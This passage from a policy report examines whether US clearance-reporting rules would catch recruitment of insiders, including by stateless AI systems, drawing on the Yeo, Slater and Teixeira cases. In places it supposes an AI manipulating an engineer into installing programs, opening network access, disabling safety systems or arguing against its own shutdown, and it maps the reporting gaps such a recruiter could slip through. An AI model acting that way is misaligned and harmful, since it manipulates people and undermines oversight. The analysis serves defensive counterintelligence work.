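| Had foreign business, professional or social connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |
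| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

Money has been the most common motive throughout, which supports having a Guideline F. But by the last period it motivated only slightly more people (25) than divided loyalties did (24). Most of the recent spies were paid nothing, but this doesn't mean that most of them didn't want money. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything, and only about a quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause.

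A credit check can find debts but not the other reasons a person might want money. Ames first wanted $50,000 to pay what he owed, but he later explained that the money mattered because "it said Rick Ames was not a failure".

The figures on foreign ties are harder to interpret. Since 1990, 31 of the 67 spies had foreign relatives and 39 had other foreign connections. These figures seem to support Guideline B, but they can't establish whether foreign relatives make espionage more likely, because Herbig doesn't report how many loyal clearance holders have them. Her "no" category also includes people whose ties are unknown. The figures do show that a rule based only on foreign relatives would have missed at least some of the spies in every period, and possibly more than half of the recent ones.

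The guidelines' concern about coercion matches the espionage cases least well. Harvey refused the engineer a clearance because Russia might threaten his family, but nobody in Herbig's study who started spying after 1979 did so mainly because of coercion. She says coercion declined because the Iron Curtain no longer traps relatives in Eastern Europe and because blackmailers can no longer gain much by threatening to reveal that someone is gay.

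Judges may still be right to worry. If they keep refusing clearances to people with family in Russia and China, those people will have few secrets to betray, and the study will contain few cases of coercion because the screening works. These figures do not show how much of the decline is due to screening.

Of the 66 spies in the latest group whose start is known, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, and friends or relatives recruited the rest, so a foreign service made the first move in only about a quarter of these cases. The usual picture of a foreign officer hunting for vulnerable Americans therefore seems incomplete, though in most cases the secrets still went abroad. A rule about suspicious approaches, however well drafted, also cannot reach the majority who volunteer.

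Recruiters can also be Americans. Kuo came from Taiwan on a tennis scholarship and became a US citizen. He befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Unless Kuo had kept another citizenship, Bergersen's friendship with him would not have met the first part of 7(a). It would have met 7(g) if anyone had known that Kuo was working for China. Guideline F's conditions on gambling might have been more useful, because they do not depend on knowing who the friend is.

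Herbig defines divided loyalties as putting another "country or cause" before the United States. This definition is broader than Guideline B, which requires the cause to belong to someone foreign, as it usually does. For example, Paul Hall, a Navy signalman with a Secret clearance, converted to Islam, renamed himself Hassan Abujihaad and began emailing a jihadist website in London around October 2000. Investigators later found a classified plan for a Navy battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf at the home of the website's founder. A court sentenced Abujihaad to ten years in prison for disclosing it.

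No government recruited Abujihaad, who made the first contact by ordering videos. Guideline B could still have covered him, because the people he wanted to help were foreign. Non-state groups caused difficulty in criminal law well before anyone worried about AI recruiters. Secrecy News quotes Herbig's earlier study, from 2008, on the strain that cases involving "stateless transnational groups" put on the espionage statutes.

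Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. She did not do it for money. At her sentencing in 2002, she called US policy toward Cuba "cruel and unfair" and said she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. Herbig finds that many spies explain themselves this way, talking about helping someone and playing down the harm to the United States.

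A credit check would not have revealed that motive, and her opinion was no reason to refuse her a clearance, since plenty of loyal Americans thought the same about Cuba. Guidelines B and C covered her conduct, because she had a secret relationship with a foreign intelligence service and acted for a foreign government. If an AI system with no state behind it had persuaded her to help Cuba, 7(g) would probably not have applied, but Guideline C still would have once she acted, because she would still have been helping Cuba. If it had persuaded her that she owed the same help to humanity in general, neither guideline would clearly have applied.

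## The rule on reporting foreign contacts

Guideline B is of little use unless the security office knows about a clearance holder's foreign contacts, and often only she can report them. Her duty to report them comes from ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017). She must report the activities it lists before she takes part in them, or otherwise as soon as possible after they start, and she can lose her clearance if she does not.

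SEAD 3 applies to people who already have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. According to *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a briefing for contractors by Exum and McEllen, contractors' staff must start reporting earlier, while the government is still processing their clearances.

### Which contacts count

ODNI requires reports of two kinds of unofficial contact. One is any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. If the engineer with the Secret clearance thinks that a man she met at a trade show works for Russian intelligence, she must report him even if she cannot prove it and never sees him again. The term "foreign intelligence entity" probably does not cover an AI system acting for no one.

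The other kind is contact with a foreign national, and there are two ways to meet the test:

- a continuing association with a "known" foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimate contact
- any contact with a foreign national that involves "the exchange of personal information"

Clearance holders don't have to report limited or casual public contact with foreign nationals. Once they have reported a friend, they only have to give an update if the relationship changes significantly.

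How the two people met or keep in touch makes no difference. ODNI mentions the telephone, the post and the internet, so a friend the engineer has only ever messaged counts as much as one she sees every week. Talking to an AI system on a screen therefore doesn't by itself put that system outside the rule.

The word "known" is a bigger obstacle, because the engineer cannot report a friendship with a known foreign national if she believes her friend is American. ODNI used the word in the part about continuing associations but not in the part about personal information. Read literally, the second part could require her to report a stranger whose nationality she has never learned.

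The biggest obstacle to applying the rule to AI is the word "person". ODNI defines a foreign national as "any person who is not a U.S. citizen or a U.S. national". No chatbot is either, so a chatbot that counted as a person would be a foreign national, even if an American company had built it and ran it in the United States. ODNI is unlikely to have meant this. The details it asks for in a report, such as the foreign national's citizenship and occupation, also suggest that it had human beings in mind.

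The answer is the same when an AI model's developer is foreign. Someone who chats with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, is using a foreign company's product, but she is not in contact with a foreign national unless a human being is writing the replies. The rules for contractors, which eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) reproduces, have a separate term, "foreign interest", that includes foreign governments and companies as well as foreign individuals, but ODNI did not use that term in its rule on contacts.

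### How the SF-86 question differs

Applicants disclose their foreign contacts on the SF-86, which uses a somewhat different test. The question, quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019), covers close or continuing contact in the past seven years with a foreign national to whom the applicant, or her spouse or partner, is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation".

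The SF-86 question is broader than SEAD 3 in some ways, because it also covers a spouse's contacts and ties of influence or common interest. Suppose the engineer has spent a year discussing autonomous weapons online with a Norwegian activist. They never talk about their private lives and she is not especially fond of him, but he has gradually changed her mind. She should probably list him on the SF-86, but she could reasonably conclude that she has nothing to report under SEAD 3, since there is no affection, obligation, intimacy or personal information involved.

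A recruiter who appeals to a cause works mainly through influence and common interests, so the SF-86 question describes the relationship better. But the question still covers only foreign nationals, and contractor staff may have to answer it only every five years.

The SF-86 is narrower in other ways. A lawyer explained in ClearanceJobs' *Reporting Foreign Contacts* (2018) that applicants do not normally have to list fleeting contacts, business transactions or a foreign cousin they have not spoken to since childhood. SEAD 3 does not require people to be close if they exchange personal information, a phrase ODNI did not define. Sean Bigley, the clearance lawyer who compared the two tests for ClearanceJobs in 2019, thought it might cover paying a foreign shop by credit card, swapping business cards abroad or talking about one's family at a bed-and-breakfast. He worried that security offices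 would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the few that mattered.

DCSA narrowed the phrase for contractors in August 2021. As Exum and McEllen set out, an exchange of personal information is now reportable only if it meets three conditions:

- The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality, or learns them afterwards.
- She has provided information that the public could not be expected to find and that she would not willingly make public.
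- The contact is recurring, or she expects it to recur.

This deals with most of Bigley's examples. It also makes the duty to report depend explicitly on knowing the other person's nationality, which helps a recruiter who lies about where he is from.

Reporting thresholds will vary by agency, according to ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*. Some intelligence agencies want employees to report even foreigners they are only connected with on social media.

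### Working through DCSA's exercise

DCSA has also turned the rules into an exercise that helps contractor staff decide whether to report a contact. Exum and McEllen reprint a version with eight questions. Depending on each answer, the employee moves to the next question, stops, or speaks to her facility security officer, who is responsible for security at the contractor.

Suppose the engineer has a friend called Marta, a Brazilian nurse in São Paulo whom she met in an online running group. They message most days, and the engineer has told Marta about the drinking that led to her own arrest. The engineer also has an AI companion, an app that its maker openly sells as software. She talks to it every night about the same things and has become attached to it.

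| Question | Marta | The AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does she know or suspect a link to a foreign intelligence entity? | No | No |
| 2. Is this a marriage or legal partnership? | No | No |
| 3. Is this a cohabitant, meaning someone she lives with and is committed to? | No | No |
| 4. Is this the adoption of a foreign child? | No | No |
| 5. Is the person a US citizen or US national? | No | No, since there is no person |
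| 6. Is this a continuing relationship with a known foreign national that involves affection, intimate contact or obligation? | Yes, so she reports it | No, since it is not a foreign national |
| 7. Does contact with a foreign national meet the three conditions on personal information? | Not reached | No, for the same reason |
| 8. Is this a foreign roommate of more than 30 days? | Not reached | No |

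Marta is an easy case. The engineer reports her name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the friendship, how long it has lasted, whether it continues and how often they are in touch. The report is not an accusation against either of them. If Marta also had a US passport, the instruction at question 5 would be not to report her, even though she lives in Brazil.

Neither question 6 nor question 7 covers the chatbot, because both require a foreign national. The relationship meets nearly all of their criteria, since the engineer is fond of the chatbot, has told it private things and expects to talk to it tomorrow. Question 5 is awkward to answer about a chatbot, but it does not decide the outcome, because answering "no" or "I don't know" takes her to question 6.

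The security officer could still hear about the chatbot in a few ways. If the engineer suspected that a foreign intelligence service was running the app, she would have to report it at question 1. If she answered "I don't know" at question 7, the instruction would be to discuss it with the security officer. If she were still unsure at the end, the officer would have to look for further guidance. But she would first have to think of doing an exercise about "contacts and relationships" for an app on her phone, and most people probably wouldn't.

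The result changes if an AI system poses as a human. For the supposed Canadian in Toronto, the engineer answers "yes" at question 6, and her report might be useful because an investigator who looked for him would not find him. For the supposed American in Ohio, she stops at question 5, as she would for a human spy with a convincing American identity, so this weakness is not specific to AI.

### Requests for secrets

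SEAD 3 also imposes a reporting duty that does not depend on anyone's nationality. Clearance holders must report attempted "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain classified information, or other information the law specifically prohibits them from disclosing, "regardless of means". Elicitation is drawing information out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* confirms that the duty applies at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

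ODNI listed the acts here without limiting who might commit them. The engineer must report an attempt by a Russian officer, but also by her neighbor, her brother or a journalist. There is no good reason to exclude an AI system. ODNI asks for the "name of individual(s) involved" only where that is available and applicable. It also asks for the method of contact, the electronic address and the type of information sought, all of which she could probably provide for a chatbot.

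So if an AI system asked her for classified missile test results, she would have to report it, no matter who built it or how good the cause seemed. Clearance rules therefore do cover recruiters with no state behind them when those recruiters openly ask for secrets.

The duty covers only information that is classified or specifically protected by law, such as tax records. If a chatbot asked a clearance holder which colleagues were unhappy at work, the duty usually wouldn't apply, although a recruiter could make good use of the answer.

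This duty also covers only attempts to obtain information. An AI system might instead ask the engineer to install a program, leave a network connection open, or argue in a meeting against shutting the system down. An AI seeking computing power or more freedom to operate could well prefer such favors to documents. Some of them could do more damage than a leak, but the engineer would not have to report the request under this duty unless the favor was a way of getting at protected information.

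It can also be hard to tell when the duty to report begins. Like the reporting duty in Clinton's 1995 order, this one begins only when somebody seeks the information. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes how its author created an AI companion called Jed, which asked "So what do you do?" that same morning. A spy might start with the same question, but it is also ordinary small talk. If clearance holders reported it every time, they would create the flood of trivial reports that Bigley worried about.

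The duty to report depends on the person the recruiter is trying to win over. The engineer is likely to report a clumsy request from a chatbot she distrusts. If she has already decided the AI system is right, she will probably say nothing. The government could then revoke her clearance for failing to report, but only after learning of the request some other way.

SEAD 3 imposes a similar duty for contacts with the media, which also requires no foreign tie. A clearance holder must report a journalist who seeks classified or legally protected information, even if the holder refuses to provide it. ODNI defines the media as "any person, organization, or entity" that gathers or publishes information for the public, including on the internet. "Entity" is much easier to apply to software than "person". If an AI system ran its own website exposing official secrets, this duty might cover contact with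 it, although the duty to report elicitation would usually cover the same request.

### What colleagues and employers must report

Someone a recruiter has persuaded may stay silent, so it matters that colleagues must report too. SEAD 3 requires covered individuals to tell their agency about certain conduct by other covered individuals. This conduct includes unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, crime, misuse of government computer systems and unwillingness to follow security rules. It also includes "any activity that raises doubts" about whether a colleague should keep her clearance.

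None of these items requires a foreign tie. A colleague who saw the engineer copying files for an AI system would have to report her, and probably also if she said she planned to copy them. It is much less clear that he should report her for saying that the AI had made some good points. Agreeing with an argument is hardly an "activity", and the experience of the 1950s is a good reason not to interpret the word too broadly.

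In practice, ODNI expects people to report a good deal. Its question-and-answer sheet advises employees to report a colleague whom the police have stopped just once for drunk driving. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) tells military and civilian staff to report any conduct, their own or a colleague's, that may meet a disqualifying condition in SEAD 4. People who fail to report facts about a co-worker may put their own clearances at risk.

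How well this works is uncertain. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the directive, mentions several espionage cases in which co-workers had noticed unusual behavior but did not know how to report it, or to whom. Conversations with a chatbot on a private phone would give colleagues less to notice.

Contractors have further reporting duties under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*, text as of July 2026). The company itself must make the reports, and it must have procedures to ensure that its cleared employees know what to tell the security officer.

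A company must report "suspicious contacts" with its cleared employees. These include efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to get unauthorized access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. The part on elicitation goes further than SEAD 3 because it is not limited to classified or legally protected information, so the chatbot's question about unhappy colleagues might count.

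The difficulty is the word "individual", which normally means a human being. A company could still argue that it should report an approach by an AI system, because the regulation introduces these efforts with the word "including", which implies that the list is not complete. Reporting would be sensible in any case, since the regulation does not forbid reporting more than the minimum.

An earlier version of the rule was broader. *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, a page from DCSA's predecessor, DSS, defined suspicious contacts to include efforts "to compromise a cleared employee". That phrase, which is not in the current definition, would have covered a recruiter who was winning someone over but had not yet asked for information, or who wanted a different kind of favor.

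Companies must also report "adverse information" about their cleared employees. This covers anything that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or character, suggests that she may be less able to protect classified information, or suggests that she is an insider threat. The eCFR's definition of an insider threat includes insiders who do harm "unwittingly", so an engineer whom an AI system had tricked into doing harm would fit it.

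This is the broadest of the reporting duties. It depends on the employee rather than the recruiter, so it applies whether or not software counts as a person. The company must report what it knows even after she leaves or is dismissed. But it may not report rumor or innuendo, so it needs some evidence about her, such as a log showing that she installed an unauthorized program.

Companies must also tell the FBI in writing about actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at their sites. Sabotage would include some of the favors that the duty to report elicitation doesn't cover. If the engineer disabled a safety system because an AI had asked her to, her employer would have to report it even though she had disclosed no information.

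Together, these duties leave a smaller gap than the rule on foreign contacts alone suggests. The gap is mainly the early stage, when an AI system is becoming the engineer's confidant or asking for a favor that does not involve information, and she has not yet done anything wrong. A report would be most useful then, because the security office could still warn her.

### Guidance on chatbots and AI companions

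No published official guidance appears to treat a chatbot or an AI companion as a reportable contact, whether it is American or foreign.

Existing guidance treats chatbots as software that might leak information. A March 2026 notice from ISOO, the office that oversees how agencies protect classified information, prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments not approved for that information (ISOO, 2026). The notice does not cover what an AI system might say to the user.

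Officials have taken the same approach to DeepSeek. On January 24, 2025, the Navy told its members not to use the company's models "in any capacity", including for personal purposes, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Pentagon started blocking DeepSeek on its networks four days later. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove it, according to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The department was concerned about data going to servers in China, possible malware and the risk to federal computer systems.

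These bans can still affect someone's clearance. A sailor who kept chatting with DeepSeek at home would be disobeying the Navy's instruction, and a colleague who knew might have to report it as an unwillingness to follow rules. But the offense would be using forbidden software, so another sailor who was just as attached to an American chatbot would have broken no such rule.

Adjudicators may be starting to take an interest anyway. John Berry, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, wrote in ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) that his firm was already seeing questions about AI use in intelligence agencies' clearance cases. He thinks using a companion app is not disqualifying in itself, but relying on one excessively could raise doubts about a person's judgment or vulnerability to manipulation. An agency that wanted to know about such relationships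 would not have to wait for ODNI to redefine "foreign national," because SEAD 3 lets agency heads add their own reporting requirements.

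## The Yeo and Slater cases, in which the contact's identity was hidden

Clearance holders can report only what they know about a contact, and a recruiter can lie about almost all of it. Two federal prosecutions show how well the reporting rules work when that happens. Jun Wei Yeo, who also went by Dickson, paid Americans to write reports without telling them that the reports went to Chinese intelligence. David Slater, a civilian employee of the Air Force, passed secrets to someone on a dating site whom the government has never publicly identified.

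### Yeo's consultancy

Yeo was a Singaporean doctoral student in public policy. In 2015 he gave a talk in Beijing on Southeast Asian politics, and people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo accepted when he pleaded guilty. One of them asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused but kept working for them.

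Yeo's handlers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. They advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. He searched a professional networking site almost every day, and its algorithm kept suggesting new people. In 2018, on a handler's instructions, he also advertised jobs at a fake consulting company with the same name as a prominent American firm. He received more than 400 résumés and told investigators that 90 percent came from US military and government staff with clearances.

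Prosecutors described three of the Americans he recruited, without naming them.

| | Air Force civilian | Army officer | State Department employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Around 2015, on the networking site | After answering the fake job advertisement | 2018 or 2019, on the networking site |
| Work | The F-35B fighter program | An assignment at the Pentagon | Not described |
| What he confided | Money troubles | Trauma from tours in Afghanistan | Money troubles and unhappiness at work |
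| What he provided | A report, and information on what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region | A report on how a US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China | A report on a serving member of the cabinet |
| Payment | Amount not given | $2,000 or more | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, and he mentioned Korea to the officer. Prosecutors did not allege that any of the reports contained classified information, and the topics could have come from an ordinary think tank. But other details suggested that something was wrong. Yeo paid the officer through the officer's wife's bank account. The State Department employee told Yeo he was afraid of losing his pension if the department found out, so he seems to have known that it would object, even if he did not know who was buying the report.

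One handler offered Yeo more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask the officer for classified information and to admit that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement stopped him at the airport and arrested him before he could do either.

Yeo pleaded guilty on July 24, 2020, to acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general (Justice Department, *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty*). A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison (Justice Department, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*). The department does not say in its account whether the three Americans faced prosecution or discipline.

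### What Yeo's recruits had to report

The Air Force civilian may well have had no government-wide duty to report Yeo when their contact began in 2015. SEAD 3 did not yet exist, and although Clinton's 1995 order required him to report people who sought unauthorized access to classified information, there is no public evidence that Yeo asked him for any. The Air Force may have had stricter rules of its own, and SEAD 3 would have applied if the two men were still in touch after June 2017.

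The other two men dealt with Yeo when SEAD 3 was in force, and it probably bound them both, though prosecutors confirmed a clearance only for the Air Force civilian. They had to report contact with a foreign intelligence entity only if they knew or suspected that Yeo worked for one. The officer did not yet have to report an attempt to obtain classified information, because Yeo never got to make the request. On the published facts, neither man broke these two rules, because the rules did not yet apply.

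The rule on foreign nationals applies differently. Both men had exchanged personal information with a foreigner by telling Yeo about their private troubles. The officer met Yeo several times in the United States and very likely learned that he came from Singapore. If so, the officer had to report the friendship, probably in the first half of 2019, when Yeo was living in the Washington area. The Asian clients alone would not have triggered this duty, since the officer had no contact with them.

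It isn't publicly known whether either man reported Yeo. The State Department employee feared for his pension, which suggests he did not. A report could have been useful despite naming the wrong employer and a friendly country. A security officer who heard that a Singaporean was paying a Pentagon officer to write about Afghanistan and China would have had good reason to ask who the client was.

### Slater's correspondent

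Slater retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. From August 2021 he worked in a classified area at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, with a Top Secret clearance. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) lists the training he took that August, which included two courses on counterintelligence awareness and reporting.

About six months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Slater began attending classified briefings on the war. He was also writing regularly, by email and on a messaging platform, to someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. The indictment gives these dates, all in 2022:

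- March 7: She asked whether he thought an American intelligence report about Russian troops was reliable.
- March 11: She asked what was on the screens "in the special room".
- March 15: She said he had been the first to tell her that NATO members were traveling by train, and called him "my secret informant love".
- March 18: She asked whether NATO and President Biden had "a secret plan to help us".
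- March 28: He sent her Secret information about military targets.
- April 13: He sent her Secret information about Russian military capabilities.
- April 14: She thanked him for the news that two American officials were going to Kyiv.

A senator and a member of the House visited Ukraine on that last date, the first US officials to do so since the invasion, according to Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025).

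Agents arrested Slater on March 2, 2024, the Justice Department announced. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to disclose national defense information, and prosecutors dropped two other counts. Brading, writing for the Air Force's investigators in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, reports that on October 8 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000.

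Court papers do not identify the correspondent or indicate whether she was working for Ukraine or Russia. A spokeswoman for the US attorney's office told the Associated Press that the office could not provide that information (*Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years*, 2025). The US attorney had called the contact an "unknown online personality" in the Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, though the government may know more than it has said.

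It is also unclear what Slater believed, since nobody explained his motive at the plea hearing. The indictment mentions no payment. The messages combined affection with the defense of Ukraine, a cause his own government supported, so he may have thought he was helping an ally even if the correspondent was working for Russia.

### What Slater had to report

Slater had two duties to report, and he apparently ignored both.

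The first concerned foreign nationals. His correspondent claimed to live in Ukraine and wrote about "our news" and help for "us", so he had good reason to think she was Ukrainian. By mid-March she was calling him "love" and "beloved". Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer writing for ClearanceJobs (2025), argues that the two had become "bound by affection", the wording of the SF-86 question. The relationship probably also met SEAD 3's similar test.

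The second was the duty to report anyone who tries to obtain classified information. Her March 7 question was ambiguous, since a frightened Ukrainian might ask any American officer the same thing, but her question about the screens was clearly such an attempt. By March 11 at the latest, he had a duty to go to his security office. That was 17 days before the first disclosure for which prosecutors charged him. He may have had less time than that, because her March 15 message shows that he had already told her at least one thing before it was public.

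The contact's true identity did not affect either duty. Slater would still have had to report the contact as a Ukrainian woman even if "she" had been a man in Moscow.

A better-drafted rule probably would not have stopped Slater. He had recent training, his contact was openly foreign, and she asked him directly for secrets. The case of the Army officer at the Pentagon is harder for the rules to address, because Yeo was careful to ask for nothing secret until he had gained the man's trust and paid him.

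### The government's warnings

Neither case seems to have led the government to rewrite the reporting rules. Agencies have instead issued a series of warnings, mostly about fake employers like Yeo's rather than online romances.

In April 2025, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of ODNI, published *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*. The paper's warning signs include unusually high pay, heavy flattery, a hiring process that takes only weeks, and a recruiter in a hurry to move to a more secure messaging service. NCSC also warned that recruiters may first ask for reports on harmless topics and then demand sensitive information, and that they may seem to represent a firm from a "non-alerting country", one that would not put an American on guard. Singapore would be a good example.

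In December 2025 the FBI released another warning, a video about fake job offers that asked people to report any "suspicious request for information", according to Sahara Reporters (2025). Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced charges that year in at least five cases against current or former government personnel accused of passing information to foreign intelligence services. Some insiders in recent cases believed their contacts were real employers or clients.

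On June 3, 2026, the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their first joint bulletin of this kind. The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American edition, sets out how China's military intelligence recruits people through job sites:

1. A recruiter advertises for something like a defense analyst and ranks the résumés by likely access to sensitive information.
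2. If there is an interview, it is online, and the recruiter may ask about government contacts or military duties.
3. The candidate writes a trial report, for example on international trade.
4. The recruiter says the client needs "more privileged information", and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. The candidate receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a report, often from the account of someone she has never met.

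The recruiters claim to be outside China. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* says the agencies consider luring people with job advertisements a newer method that is now used on a large scale, but Yeo was already doing it in 2018. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely fabricated".

A week later the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies and foundations. According to the Justice Department, the people behind them had been recruiting since November 2023, using false or stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They denied that any foreign government was involved. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, points out that one company had given its staff the names of characters from the film *Anchorman*. FDD doubts that seizures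 will stop such schemes for long. After the government took down a network of fake Russian news sites in 2024, the operators rebuilt them within 24 hours.

The warnings go further than the reporting rules. They are addressed to former employees, whom SEAD 3 usually no longer binds, and they cover the early stage, when the contact looks harmless. The "non-public" information that these recruiters want can be unclassified, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), so SEAD 3 may not require anyone to report a request for it. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* explains that the early stage matters because people have often already shared something they should not have by the time they realize that a client is not genuine.

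But most of this is advice, and someone who ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule. Outside work is an exception. NCSC tells current employees to declare all of it, including gig work, and to get permission in advance. If the Army officer's own rules required that in 2019, he would have had to disclose the consultancy job even if he had thought Yeo was American.

### If the contacts had seemed American

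Yeo was Singaporean and talked about clients in Asia, and Slater's correspondent said she lived in Ukraine, so the targets in both cases could have noticed a foreign connection. An AI recruiter might offer no such clue.

If Yeo had passed as an American with clients in Chicago, the officer would have had no known foreign national and no request for secrets to report. Unless a rule on outside work applied, he could have kept writing reports for months without having to tell anyone. If Slater's correspondent had claimed to live in Ohio, Slater would not have had to report a foreign contact, but he would still have had to report her question about the screens.

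The two cases show that an insider may help someone whose real identity he does not know, in return for a modest fee or for affection. They are not direct evidence about AI recruiters. Yeo was human, and Slater's correspondent almost certainly was too, since the messages ended months before the release of ChatGPT.

The criminal charges also depended on foreign governments to different degrees. Yeo's crime was acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, so prosecutors could not have used that charge if he had collected the same reports for a private client or an AI system. They convicted Slater without publicly establishing whom, if anyone, his correspondent worked for. But he pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which requires at least two people, and the counts they dropped accused him of giving information to a "person" not entitled to it. If the correspondent had been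 only software, his lawyer could have argued that these charges did not apply. The grounds for seizing the 13 websites were bribery, identity theft and international money laundering, none of which requires proof that a foreign government was involved.

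## The Teixeira leak and the guidelines that need no foreign tie

Unlike Yeo's recruits and Slater, who were each asked for information, Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, apparently needed no encouragement to leak it. He shared classified documents with a group of gamers on Discord, a chat service. He posted hundreds of pages in 2022 and 2023, many of them Top Secret, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. There is no public evidence that a foreign service recruited him, or that anyone paid or threatened him.

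Teixeira's case is a good test of the guidelines that require no foreign tie, because an adjudicator would have had to rely almost entirely on them. Guideline B might have played a small part, since some members of the group reportedly lived abroad. The case is less useful for understanding recruitment, because nobody had to persuade him to leak.

### What investigators knew about him

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019, and an adjudicator approved him for Top Secret information on June 29, 2021, when he was 19. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) gives the fullest official account of what happened next. He maintained computers for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod, which required access to the military's Top Secret network. That access also let him read the intelligence on it.

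Teixeira's background check turned up some negative information. The adjudicator weighed it under the whole-person concept and approved him anyway. The Inspector General thought there were signs that he could have been a candidate for enhanced monitoring, which SEAD 4 allows as a condition of approval. His unit learned that he had a clearance but not what the investigators had found, because DCSA does not routinely share such findings.

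Prosecutors later said that Teixeira's high school suspended him in March 2018 after a classmate heard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been discussing a video game. A background check might well have uncovered the incident. The local police refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks, and when he applied again later, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to approve it.

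Guideline E covers "disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior", but only in combination with other information about the person. Teixeira was 16 when he made the remarks, and three years had passed, both of which adjudicators are supposed to take into account. In 2021, without knowing about the leak, an adjudicator could reasonably have put the remarks down to immaturity, and talking about violence at school is weak evidence that someone will leak documents.

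### What his unit saw

On four occasions, people in Teixeira's unit noticed him reading intelligence he did not need. Each time, the facts already matched at least one disqualifying condition in SEAD 4.

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor but wrote nothing down | K: viewing information beyond one's need to know |
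| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop his research; wrote a memo | K: the same, and possibly breaking the rules on protecting classified information |
| October 25, 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others, apparently from Top Secret material | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a second memo | K: inappropriate efforts to obtain information |
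| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo; gave security officials a much milder version | K: the same; E: a pattern of rule violations |

Nobody read the sticky note or checked that Teixeira had shredded it. When leaders at the October briefing questioned him, he said the information was classified but also available from open sources, which the Inspector General did not believe.

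Three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood that they had to report what they knew to security officials and deliberately did not. Some feared that the officials might "overreact". The Air Force said in a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023) that there was no evidence his supervisors knew about the leaks themselves.

The Inspector General concluded that a full report from any of the three would probably have led officials to restrict his access, and might have shortened the leak by several months. It would not have prevented the leak, which the FBI believes began in February 2022, about five months before anyone noticed Teixeira reading material he shouldn't. At first he posted passages he had retyped. Afraid that someone would catch him copying documents at work, he began taking them home, and around January 2023 he switched to posting photographs of them.

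So the earliest warning a colleague could have passed on came well after the first harm. Guideline K can in principle apply to someone who snoops before leaking, but here nobody noticed the snooping until the leaking was under way.

### Why nobody reported him

Fear of an overreaction was only part of the explanation. Military rules on reporting security incidents were inconsistent, and some airmen wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Many also believed that a Top Secret clearance entitled them to read anything they could find on the network. The unit had encouraged this belief by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings, which it called "know your why". The briefings were meant to motivate the staff, but they contained more classified information than the staff needed and made it harder to reprimand anyone for being curious.

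The Inspector General also described some mundane weaknesses:

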